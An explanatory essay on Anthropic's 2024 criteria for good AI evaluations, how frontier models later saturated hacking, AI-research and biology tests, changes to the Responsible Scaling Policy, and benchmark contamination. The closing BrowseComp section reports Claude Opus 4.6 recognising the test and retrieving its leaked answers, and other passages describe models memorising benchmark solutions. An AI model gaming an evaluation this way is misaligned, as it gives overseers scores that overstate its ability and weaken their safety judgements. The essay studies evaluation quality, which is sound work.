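# Anthropic's 2024 criteria for a good AI evaluation

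## The ten criteria in Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations

On 1 July 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, offered to pay outside organisations to build tests of advanced AI models. It announced the offer in a blog post, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, which also listed ten characteristics of a good test (the 2024 criteria). The post gave each one to three sentences, and Anthropic said it had learned them by trial and error.

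An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the result. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, used to compare models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, that gives a single accuracy score. In Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), an account of the company's own testing troubles, Deep Ganguli and three colleagues used MMLU to show how much can go wrong with even a simple test. The paper anticipates several of the 2024 criteria.

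Anthropic said it was funding new evaluations because demand for good, safety-relevant ones was outpacing supply. It had already argued, in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), that the AI sector needs effective third-party testing, which requires good evaluations. The call covered three areas. The first, AI Safety Level assessments, meant tests for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous operation, and deception by the model itself. The second, advanced capability and safety metrics, included harder science questions, tests in more languages, and measures of social effects such as bias and dependence. The third was tooling, such as software that would let a biologist who cannot program build an evaluation, and support for uplift trials, which are controlled experiments comparing how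 well people do a task with and without a model's help.

The phrase "AI Safety Level" (ASL) comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards the company must have in place to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. A system that only plays chess is ASL-1. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous ability, such as giving bioweapon instructions that are too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine would find. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows low-level autonomy.

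Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 in July 2024. Version 1.0 of its policy, which it replaced that October, contained what Anthropic (2023) called "an early guess" at the definition, with examples such as AI becoming the primary source of national security risk in some major area, or a model being able to copy itself and survive in the real world indefinitely. That version also required the company to pause training if an evaluation detected the abilities of the next level and the matching safeguards were not ready.

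### The list

Under the first criterion, difficulty, an evaluation should be relevant to the capabilities listed for ASL-3 or ASL-4, "and/or human-expert level behavior". Anthropic gave no reason for this in the list, but elsewhere in the call it complained that current hacking tests were often too simplistic. An easy test also saturates quickly, meaning that all the leading models score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them.

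The second criterion is that the test should not be in the model's training data. Anthropic wrote that evaluations too often measure memorisation, whereas a good score on unseen questions suggests an ability that carries over to new ones. It qualified the criterion with "where possible and useful", which matters for outside test builders because they usually cannot check what a model was trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that developers now choose their own training sets and often do not release them.

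Criterion 3 is efficiency. An evaluation should run automatically where possible, on existing infrastructure and with minimal setup. Anthropic had learned why this matters from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the company needed significant engineering effort just to install it, could not run all of it in a reasonable time, found bugs in some of the tests and then dropped it.

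The fourth criterion is volume. Anthropic preferred evaluations with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to those with 100, "all else equal", but added that small, high-quality sets are also valuable. It didn't explain why it preferred more tasks. The usual reason is that luck affects a score on 100 questions more than a score on 10,000.

The fifth criterion, which applies only to tests of expert performance in a subject such as science, is that subject specialists should develop or review the material. MMLU was reviewed carelessly, and Anthropic's staff found questions in it with wrong answers marked as correct and others that nobody could answer.

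In its sixth criterion, Anthropic suggested that builders "consider" formats beyond multiple choice. It named tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests; model-graded evaluations, in which another AI model scores the answers; and trials with human participants. Six weeks earlier, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company had written that question sets are easy to design and quick to run, but that their constrained format may not reflect real-world risk very well.

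The seventh criterion is expert baselines. Anthropic says it is "often useful" to compare the model's performance with that of human experts in the field. A score of 60% could be alarming if specialists get 40%, or trivial if they get 95%. Anthropic was firmer about human trials in its May post, saying it had found good expert baselines especially important for getting a meaningful signal, along with enough participants and careful statistics.

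The eighth criterion is good documentation and reproducibility. Builders should record exactly how they made the evaluation and its likely limitations or pitfalls, and use a shared format where possible. Anthropic named Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from UK AISI (the British government's AI testing institute), and a format from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In the 2023 post, Ganguli and colleagues reported that trivial changes to MMLU, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Laboratories also ran the benchmark in different ways, some using prompting methods known to raise scores. Two teams could therefore publish different figures for the same model without either making a mistake, and a reader could not tell why without the documentation.

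Under criterion 9, the builder writes one to five questions, runs a model on them, and reads the transcripts (the full record of what the model produced) before scaling up. Anthropic warned that the builder will frequently find that the test is too easy or does not capture the intended ability. The company had earlier tested its models with the Bias Benchmark for QA, which scores social stereotyping from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some models scored 0, and the team took this as progress until one of the benchmark's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not answering them, and Ganguli and colleagues called the results "technically unbiased" but also "completely useless". Anthropic did not cite this episode in 2024, but it shows why reading transcripts matters, since a handful of them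 would have exposed the problem before anyone computed a score.

The last criterion, realistic threat modelling, is the most demanding. A threat model is a specific account of who could cause what harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. If an AI model scores highly on a safety evaluation, experts should ideally believe that it could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that, in its experience, when models did well, experts usually realised that a high score on that version of the test was not enough to worry them.

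This criterion fits poorly with the policy the tests were meant to serve. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic described evaluations as conservative warning signs that should trigger somewhat below the level of real concern. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods) so that it could keep training safely while the tests ran. A working test with that much margin will trigger while experts are still fairly calm. A high score that leaves experts unworried can therefore mean either that the test is bad or that it is giving early warning as intended, and Anthropic's wording does not distinguish the two.

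### A hacking challenge against the list

For cybersecurity, Anthropic suggested that a good evaluation might resemble a new "capture the flag" challenge, or CTF, with no public solution. In a CTF, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Anthropic was interested in the steps of a real attack: discovering a vulnerability, writing code to exploit it, and moving to other machines on the same network. It wanted tests near the level of advanced persistent threats, the most capable and best-resourced attackers.

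Suppose a security firm writes fifty such challenges. Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare the model's string with the flag, and the format isn't multiple choice. The challenges are new, so the model cannot have memorised the solutions until someone publishes them. Professionals write the challenges, and the firm can pay other professionals to attempt them, which gives an expert baseline. If the firm starts with two challenges and reads the transcripts, it may find that the model guessed a flag from a carelessly named file, and fix that before writing the other forty-eight. The firm can document the set by packaging it in Inspect with notes on its known weaknesses.

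Fifty challenges is far short of 1,000, so the set would have to rely on Anthropic's allowance for small, high-quality evaluations. Threat modelling is a harder problem, because capturing a flag only shows that the model can break into a system designed to be breakable. Whether it could damage a power grid depends on other things, such as whether defenders notice and respond, and whether it can break into software that wasn't designed as a challenge. A security expert could reasonably remain unworried by a perfect score. To change that expert's mind, the firm would need longer scenarios that chain the steps of an attack together in a realistic network, which cost more to build and take longer to run.

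### Conflicts between the criteria

The more questions an evaluation has, the more time experts need to write them. In the science part of its call, Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new questions and tasks that would challenge even graduate students. The bias benchmark had taken about two person-years of work, spread across eight people over six months, and in 2023 Ganguli and colleagues had advised governments to fund one higher-quality evaluation rather than ten lower-quality ones. They had also found that AI models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, but people still had to verify the output. Red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful behaviour, has the same limit. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) describes expert red teaming as deep, good at finding nuanced problems, and hard to scale.

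Full documentation helps other people reproduce a result, but a test that circulates freely is more likely to end up in the next model's training data. If the test covers weapons or hacking, the details may also help people who want to do harm; Fortune noted the worry that publicising vulnerabilities would only empower adversaries. Secrecy can cause problems too, even between parties who trust each other. Some national-security testing requires people with security clearances, who may then be unable to tell the developer what they found. When the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, assessed Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic knew little about its approach in advance. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that if it had known more about the approach, it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour.

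Automation can also conflict with realism. Question sets are the easiest tests to run, but Anthropic doubted how well they relate to real harm. Human trials come closer to real misuse but take a long time. Automated tasks in realistic virtual environments are informative about autonomous models, but they require heavy engineering, secure infrastructure and sometimes a person to review the model's actions. Anthropic also hoped for regular uplift trials with thousands of participants, which would require far more than "minimal setup". Standard tooling can also distort results. Stanford's HELM project prompted every developer's models in the same way, which did not match the dialogue format Anthropic had trained Claude to follow, so the company thought the scores were misleading.

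Version 1.0 of the RSP offered a partial remedy by running a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. This saves effort, provided the simple test does not miss a model that the thorough one would have caught. The 2024 call neither sets such an order nor ranks the criteria, and hedges such as "where possible" leave each builder to decide what to give up.

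### Reception and the question of independence

The trade press mostly welcomed the call. AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024) called threat modelling perhaps the most interesting item on the list. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, argued that any AI company that sets out to establish benchmarks deserves some distrust, because it can profit from tests that show its own models to be superior. It added that researchers might have to accept definitions of AI safety that they did not share, since Anthropic wanted tests that matched its own safety levels. Four days later, BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) repeated the point about definitions.

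The commercial worry applies to some parts of the call more than others. A science benchmark on which Claude did well would be good advertising, whereas a high score on a bioweapons test could, under the RSP, force the company to add safeguards or stop training. The temptation is then to favour such tests only if they are so demanding that no current model triggers them, and a rule that high scores should convince experts that a major incident is possible might well suit a company with that incentive. There is no evidence that Anthropic adopted the rule for that reason, and its experience with tests that proved too weak is enough to explain it. Still, an outside body would not have had this conflict of interest.

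The text gives more support to the worry about definitions. The difficulty criterion refers to ASL-3 and ASL-4, which are Anthropic's own categories, and Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. The same sentence allows builders to aim at human-expert performance instead, but anyone applying to write an AI Safety Level assessment was working to Anthropic's standard. Grantees would also refine their tests directly with Anthropic's specialists, which probably improves the tests and also gives the company a role in designing them.

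Anthropic said it aimed "to elevate the entire field of AI safety" with tools that everyone could use. The terms partly support this. On the application page, quoted in The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*, Anthropic said that developers could distribute their evaluations to governments, researchers and other laboratories, or sell them. Successful applicants would build a pilot over a few weeks, and Anthropic would then either expand the work or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. The Stack could not tell from this whether the purchased tests would reach the rest of the industry, and had asked Anthropic but not yet received a reply.

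Anthropic also contributes to a scheme that separates the developer further from the test. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute administers the grants independently. In the July 2024 programme, Anthropic's own team reviewed the proposals without such an intermediary. The company named no recipients or sums in its call, and no public list of recipients seems to exist.

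## What happened when models passed the hard tests

Together, three of Anthropic's criteria call for a difficult test that comes with a score from human experts and on which a high score would make experts think a major incident is possible. By late 2026, models had passed many tests that met the first two criteria, but most of those results had not alarmed experts as expected.

### The speed of saturation

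Leading models can approach a benchmark's ceiling within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, so whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which score one uses.

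Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that April, gives a broader measure. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.) Anthropic took scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks and used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level. The collection is mostly Anthropic's internal tests, so it isn't a fair sample of the field, and a benchmark can be below a model's level without being saturated. Because so few benchmarks were near Mythos Preview's level, Anthropic could only estimate its ability with wide error bars.

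### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, divides the company's safety tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation measures something that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. A model that fails it is therefore below the level of concern, but passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A model passes a rule-in evaluation by reliably performing tasks that would themselves indicate a dangerous ability.

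Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, but its tenth criterion, realistic threat modelling, in effect calls for rule-in tests. This mismatch probably explains much of why, as the company complained in 2024, models did well on the tests but experts were not worried. A harder rule-out test takes longer for a model to pass, but passing it still won't establish that the model is dangerous.

Some tests have both kinds of threshold. On a pair of long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 level of danger, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant Anthropic needed more evidence. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one and 90% on the other. Even a score above the upper threshold wasn't decisive, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after weighing all the evidence.

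A low score is only reassuring if the testers brought out the model's full ability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives an example from Meta, which had concluded from some hacking tests that a model was safe. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's reason for calling it safe was wrong.

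Anthropic also uses "saturated" for tests that can no longer rule out a danger, even when the scores are far from the ceiling. On one set of research tasks, the threshold was 0.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Such a test can still track progress between models.

### Hacking

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. On the 37 that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single attempts, up from 79% for the previous Opus model, and it solved about 100% when it had 30 tries at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. The RSP set no formal threshold for this risk, so the score did not automatically trigger any action. The company added safeguards against misuse and released the model.

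Mythos Preview then solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. This time Anthropic kept the model from general release, largely because of its hacking skills. The evidence that mattered came from real software, since a rise from 93% to 100% on Cybench can hardly explain such different decisions. Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview exploited them reliably in a formal test built from those flaws, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

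Outside testers also had the model attack simulated networks. It was the first model to complete one attack on a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on another network that simulated industrial equipment. The simulations lacked many of the defences that real organisations use.

This comes close to meeting the tenth criterion, since results on realistic tasks persuaded informed people to change their plans. However, Anthropic says its formal policy, the RSP, did not require the restriction. Some people also disputed the company's account. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If those benchmarks are too easy to separate the strongest models, equal scores on them do little to show who is right.

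### AI research

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a model would meet the relevant threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic had built automated tasks to show that models fell short of this threshold, and had based many of the pass marks on expert solutions or on estimates of how long a person would need.

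In one task, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a person about 40 hours, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental software setup and 190-fold with the standard one. In another task, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, compared with fourfold for the expert's reference solution. It missed a few targets. For example, a compiler it wrote passed 66% of the complex test cases, below the target of 90%. Still, Anthropic judged that most of these tests were no longer useful for ruling out the danger.

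Opus 4.6 beat the expert scores but was not obviously a replacement for a junior researcher. Staff said it lacked taste, struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, and could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself. The expert baselines covered short, well-defined parts of the job, which were apparently not where the model fell short.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either judged the model against a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about it on reflection, and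 gave the final result as 0 of 16.

METR (2026) reviewed this reasoning in May and found the evidence inadequate to establish Anthropic's conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion. One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further problems:

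- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and the survey would still have found that nobody expected it.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.
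- METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.
- AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

METR relied on other evidence when it agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, but the review was published without redactions.

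The survey is a poor evaluation by the 2024 criteria because it is small, outsiders can't rerun it, and no program can score it. Anthropic defended it by arguing that studying the effect on real research could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. That argument is reasonable and arguably closer to the spirit of the tenth criterion, but following it would require a better survey.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had before, but it held none. Its main reason for concluding that the model was below the threshold was that employees who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic conceded that the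 basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders.

External testers had the same problem. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks could not provide one. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the results, which looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and partly on extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

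### Biology tests and their expert baselines

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight AI companies' tests for biological weapons risk for the research group Epoch AI. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence that they ran any. Among the others, automatically scored question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had saturated most of the publicly described sets, often passing the human expert score within about two years. The companies disclosed too little about most of the remaining tests for an outsider to know what those tests measured.

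The main exception to saturation was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a demanding version of the test, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%.

The models scored more than twice as well as the virologists, with no sign of a ceiling, which appears to be the kind of alarming result that expert baselines are meant to reveal. Ho and Berg thought this made the worry that a model could help an amateur somewhat more credible. They weren't convinced, because written questions don't test hands-on skill or account for access to a laboratory. But they also weren't sure how much those obstacles matter, and thought that sceptics sometimes overstate the need for hands-on skill. Comparing models with virologists can't show whether the answers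 to these questions are what an attacker lacks.

### The uplift trials

Uplift trials come closer, because they measure what people can do with a model's help. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. They had 16 hours. Six worked with the internet alone, ten with Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview, which also made five attempts on its own. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

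Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the internet-only group. The model by itself averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the result was well above that.

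The verdict on Mythos Preview depended on the threshold of 1.8, which Anthropic had recently lowered from 4.5. Under the old threshold, the model's result would have counted as what the company had called an important signal of increasing capability. Anthropic made the change in its Opus 4.6 report after consulting experts, saying that the stricter number better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. There is little reason to suspect that it lowered the threshold to keep a model from meeting it, because it did so two months before reporting the Mythos Preview result, and Opus 4.6 would have missed either target.

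In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic describes no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

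Both trials had far fewer participants than the thousands Anthropic had hoped for in 2024. They also tested written work, and the company acknowledges that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

### When a danger can be neither ruled out nor established

Anthropic first had to act on this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers thought it behaved unlike anything they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them later.

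Ho and Berg considered the decision "largely justified". They thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons but did make the risk plausible. Stein-Perlman was more critical of the reasoning. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones the decision was based on. One threshold, which Ho and Berg also found confusing, was a fivefold improvement over a baseline of 25%, which would require a score of 125%.

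These readings are compatible. Evidence too weak to establish a danger can also be too weak to rule it out, and the decision then depends on whether danger or safety has to be proven. For Opus 4, Anthropic required safety to be proven. The weak evidence is a bigger problem for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release, which Anthropic declared below the thresholds of concern. Sonnet 4 may well have been below them, but Stein-Perlman points out that being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that a model is safe.

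By February 2026 the question had become whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state weapons programme. Anthropic decided that it could not, but admitted that the case was less clear than the company would like. One reason was that some information was restricted, so Anthropic had a limited understanding of the likely attackers and the abilities that would matter to them. Without that knowledge, nobody can say which score should cause alarm, even on a hard test.

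Outside reviewers raised related concerns about Claude Mythos 5.1, one of two configurations of the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. They agreed that it was unlikely to provide the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic's judgement relied heavily on a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the company had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. The reviewers also suspected that people had received more resources than the model on an automated biology task with a human baseline, which would make the comparison understate what the model can do.

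### The thresholds that changed

In its 2024 difficulty criterion, Anthropic told test builders to aim at the abilities listed for ASL-3 or ASL-4. In February 2026, it adopted version 3.0 of the RSP, the policy that had defined those labels. Anthropic no longer uses AI Safety Levels to name thresholds of dangerous ability and now uses them only to name groups of safeguards. It also puts less weight on ruling individual thresholds in or out and more on periodic reports about overall risk.

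The first chemical and biological threshold still concerns help for people with basic technical training, much like the ASL-3 threshold. The second now covers helping teams, such as moderately resourced groups with expert backing, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading of this wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such teams "significant help", and said it would probably revise the text.

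The AI research threshold changed more. A model used to meet it by being able to do the job of one entry-level researcher. Now it must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress enough to fit roughly two years of it into one. A separate threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to do serious damage if they pursued the wrong goals, and Anthropic believes several of its past models would already meet it.

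A builder who aimed at ASL-4 in July 2024 was aiming at a level that Anthropic later stopped using as a name for dangerous abilities. A test of entry-level research work may still be useful, but it no longer matches the threshold in the policy. The criterion's other option, human-expert performance, still means the same thing, but models now beat the experts on many of the tests described here, so a test that meets that standard is no longer necessarily hard for them. A builder could avoid the problem of changing safety levels by stating the ability a test measures and the harm that ability could lead to, rather than relying on a level's number.

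## Keeping evaluations out of the training data

A model can also pass a hard test because it saw the questions or answers in training, or came across the answers while taking the test. This is called contamination, and it makes the model's score overstate its ability. Anthropic's second criterion covers only contamination through training data.

### How test answers reach a model

In the simplest case, an exact copy of a benchmark can end up in the training set because someone posted it on the web and developers train models on huge amounts of web text. Altered copies are harder to find, because a paraphrase or translation keeps the content of a question but not its wording. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting contamination, lists two less obvious sources: later discussions of the benchmark and the document a question was based on.

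Developers can tune their models towards a known test even if none of its questions have leaked. They keep the training methods that raise their scores on a popular benchmark and drop the ones that don't, so over time their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, notes that this can happen even when developers act in good faith.

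A model with web access can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. The search results may reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, the model may open the article a question was based on, or it may find the answer itself, in which case the test only measures whether the model can copy.

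### How much a leak raises the score

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and gets all of those right, and that its accuracy on the rest is *a*. Its observed score is then:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a model has memorised 20% of an evaluation's questions and its true accuracy is 50%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Weak models gain the most. With the same 20% memorised, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 28%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 92%.

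If two models have memorised the same share of the questions, they keep their order and the gap between their scores shrinks. Real models seem to behave roughly like this. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, and found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed the models' order. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for a safety test, where the developer compares the score with a fixed threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 45% that had memorised 20% of the questions would score 56% and cross a threshold of 50%.

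A model may be able to recall a much smaller share of a benchmark's questions than its training data contained. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, while the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47%. Every benchmark question was in the first model's training data, but the formula gives a memorised share of only about 19%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average than either, 61.18%.

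### Experiments with new and planted questions

GSM8k is a public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. To find out whether models had learned this particular test rather than how to do arithmetic, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model. When other people were shown four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many problems from each set in 15 minutes, so a model that did much worse on the new set had probably overfitted to the old one.

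Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and some model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k tended to drop more. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic, though. Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Frontier models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no overfitting while its smaller ones did, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of them. If they are right, we can infer little from the result about harder tests, because a model that can already solve 95% of the problems has almost nothing to gain from memorising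 them.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, with solutions included. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but around 100 copies raised it to near the maximum. The models had only memorized the solutions, so when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of an uncontaminated model, close to zero.

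Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, got a different result with larger models. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They covered all the data from later training stages but only 1% of the initial training data, and still found such duplicates for every problem in one coding benchmark (MBPP) and for 76% of the problems in another (CodeForces).

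They then trained models on duplicates of half a benchmark's questions and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. The gain on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points at four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data. Most of the improvement did not carry over to related benchmarks. For MuSR this was a weak check, because the model scored near chance on the related test.

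The two experiments probably had different results because they used different models and training material. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could solve almost no MATH problems to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues used models that could already reason a little, and trained them on worked answers from a much stronger model.

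Their result contradicts the simple formula's assumption that accuracy on the remaining questions stays the same. It also weakens the common safeguard of publishing half of a test and keeping the other half secret, because training on the public half may raise scores on both.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in open-source software. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original fixes and the release notes that describe them are public. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

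One reason was that many tasks were flawed. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

The other problem was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task, and used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description.

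These two problems make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the function name that the instructions left out. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled which software version had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. If the audit is right, Opus 4.8 must have passed some of the flawed tasks, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering them. Anthropic screens these results for memorisation, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or remembered.

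OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were also broken. The main problem this time was faulty instructions and tests, which can't be fixed by keeping a benchmark out of the training data.

### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

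BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that leaked answers had appeared in Claude Opus 4.6's search results, and that the model had sometimes recognised the test and obtained the test's answers. In the version where several copies of the model work together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers as unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

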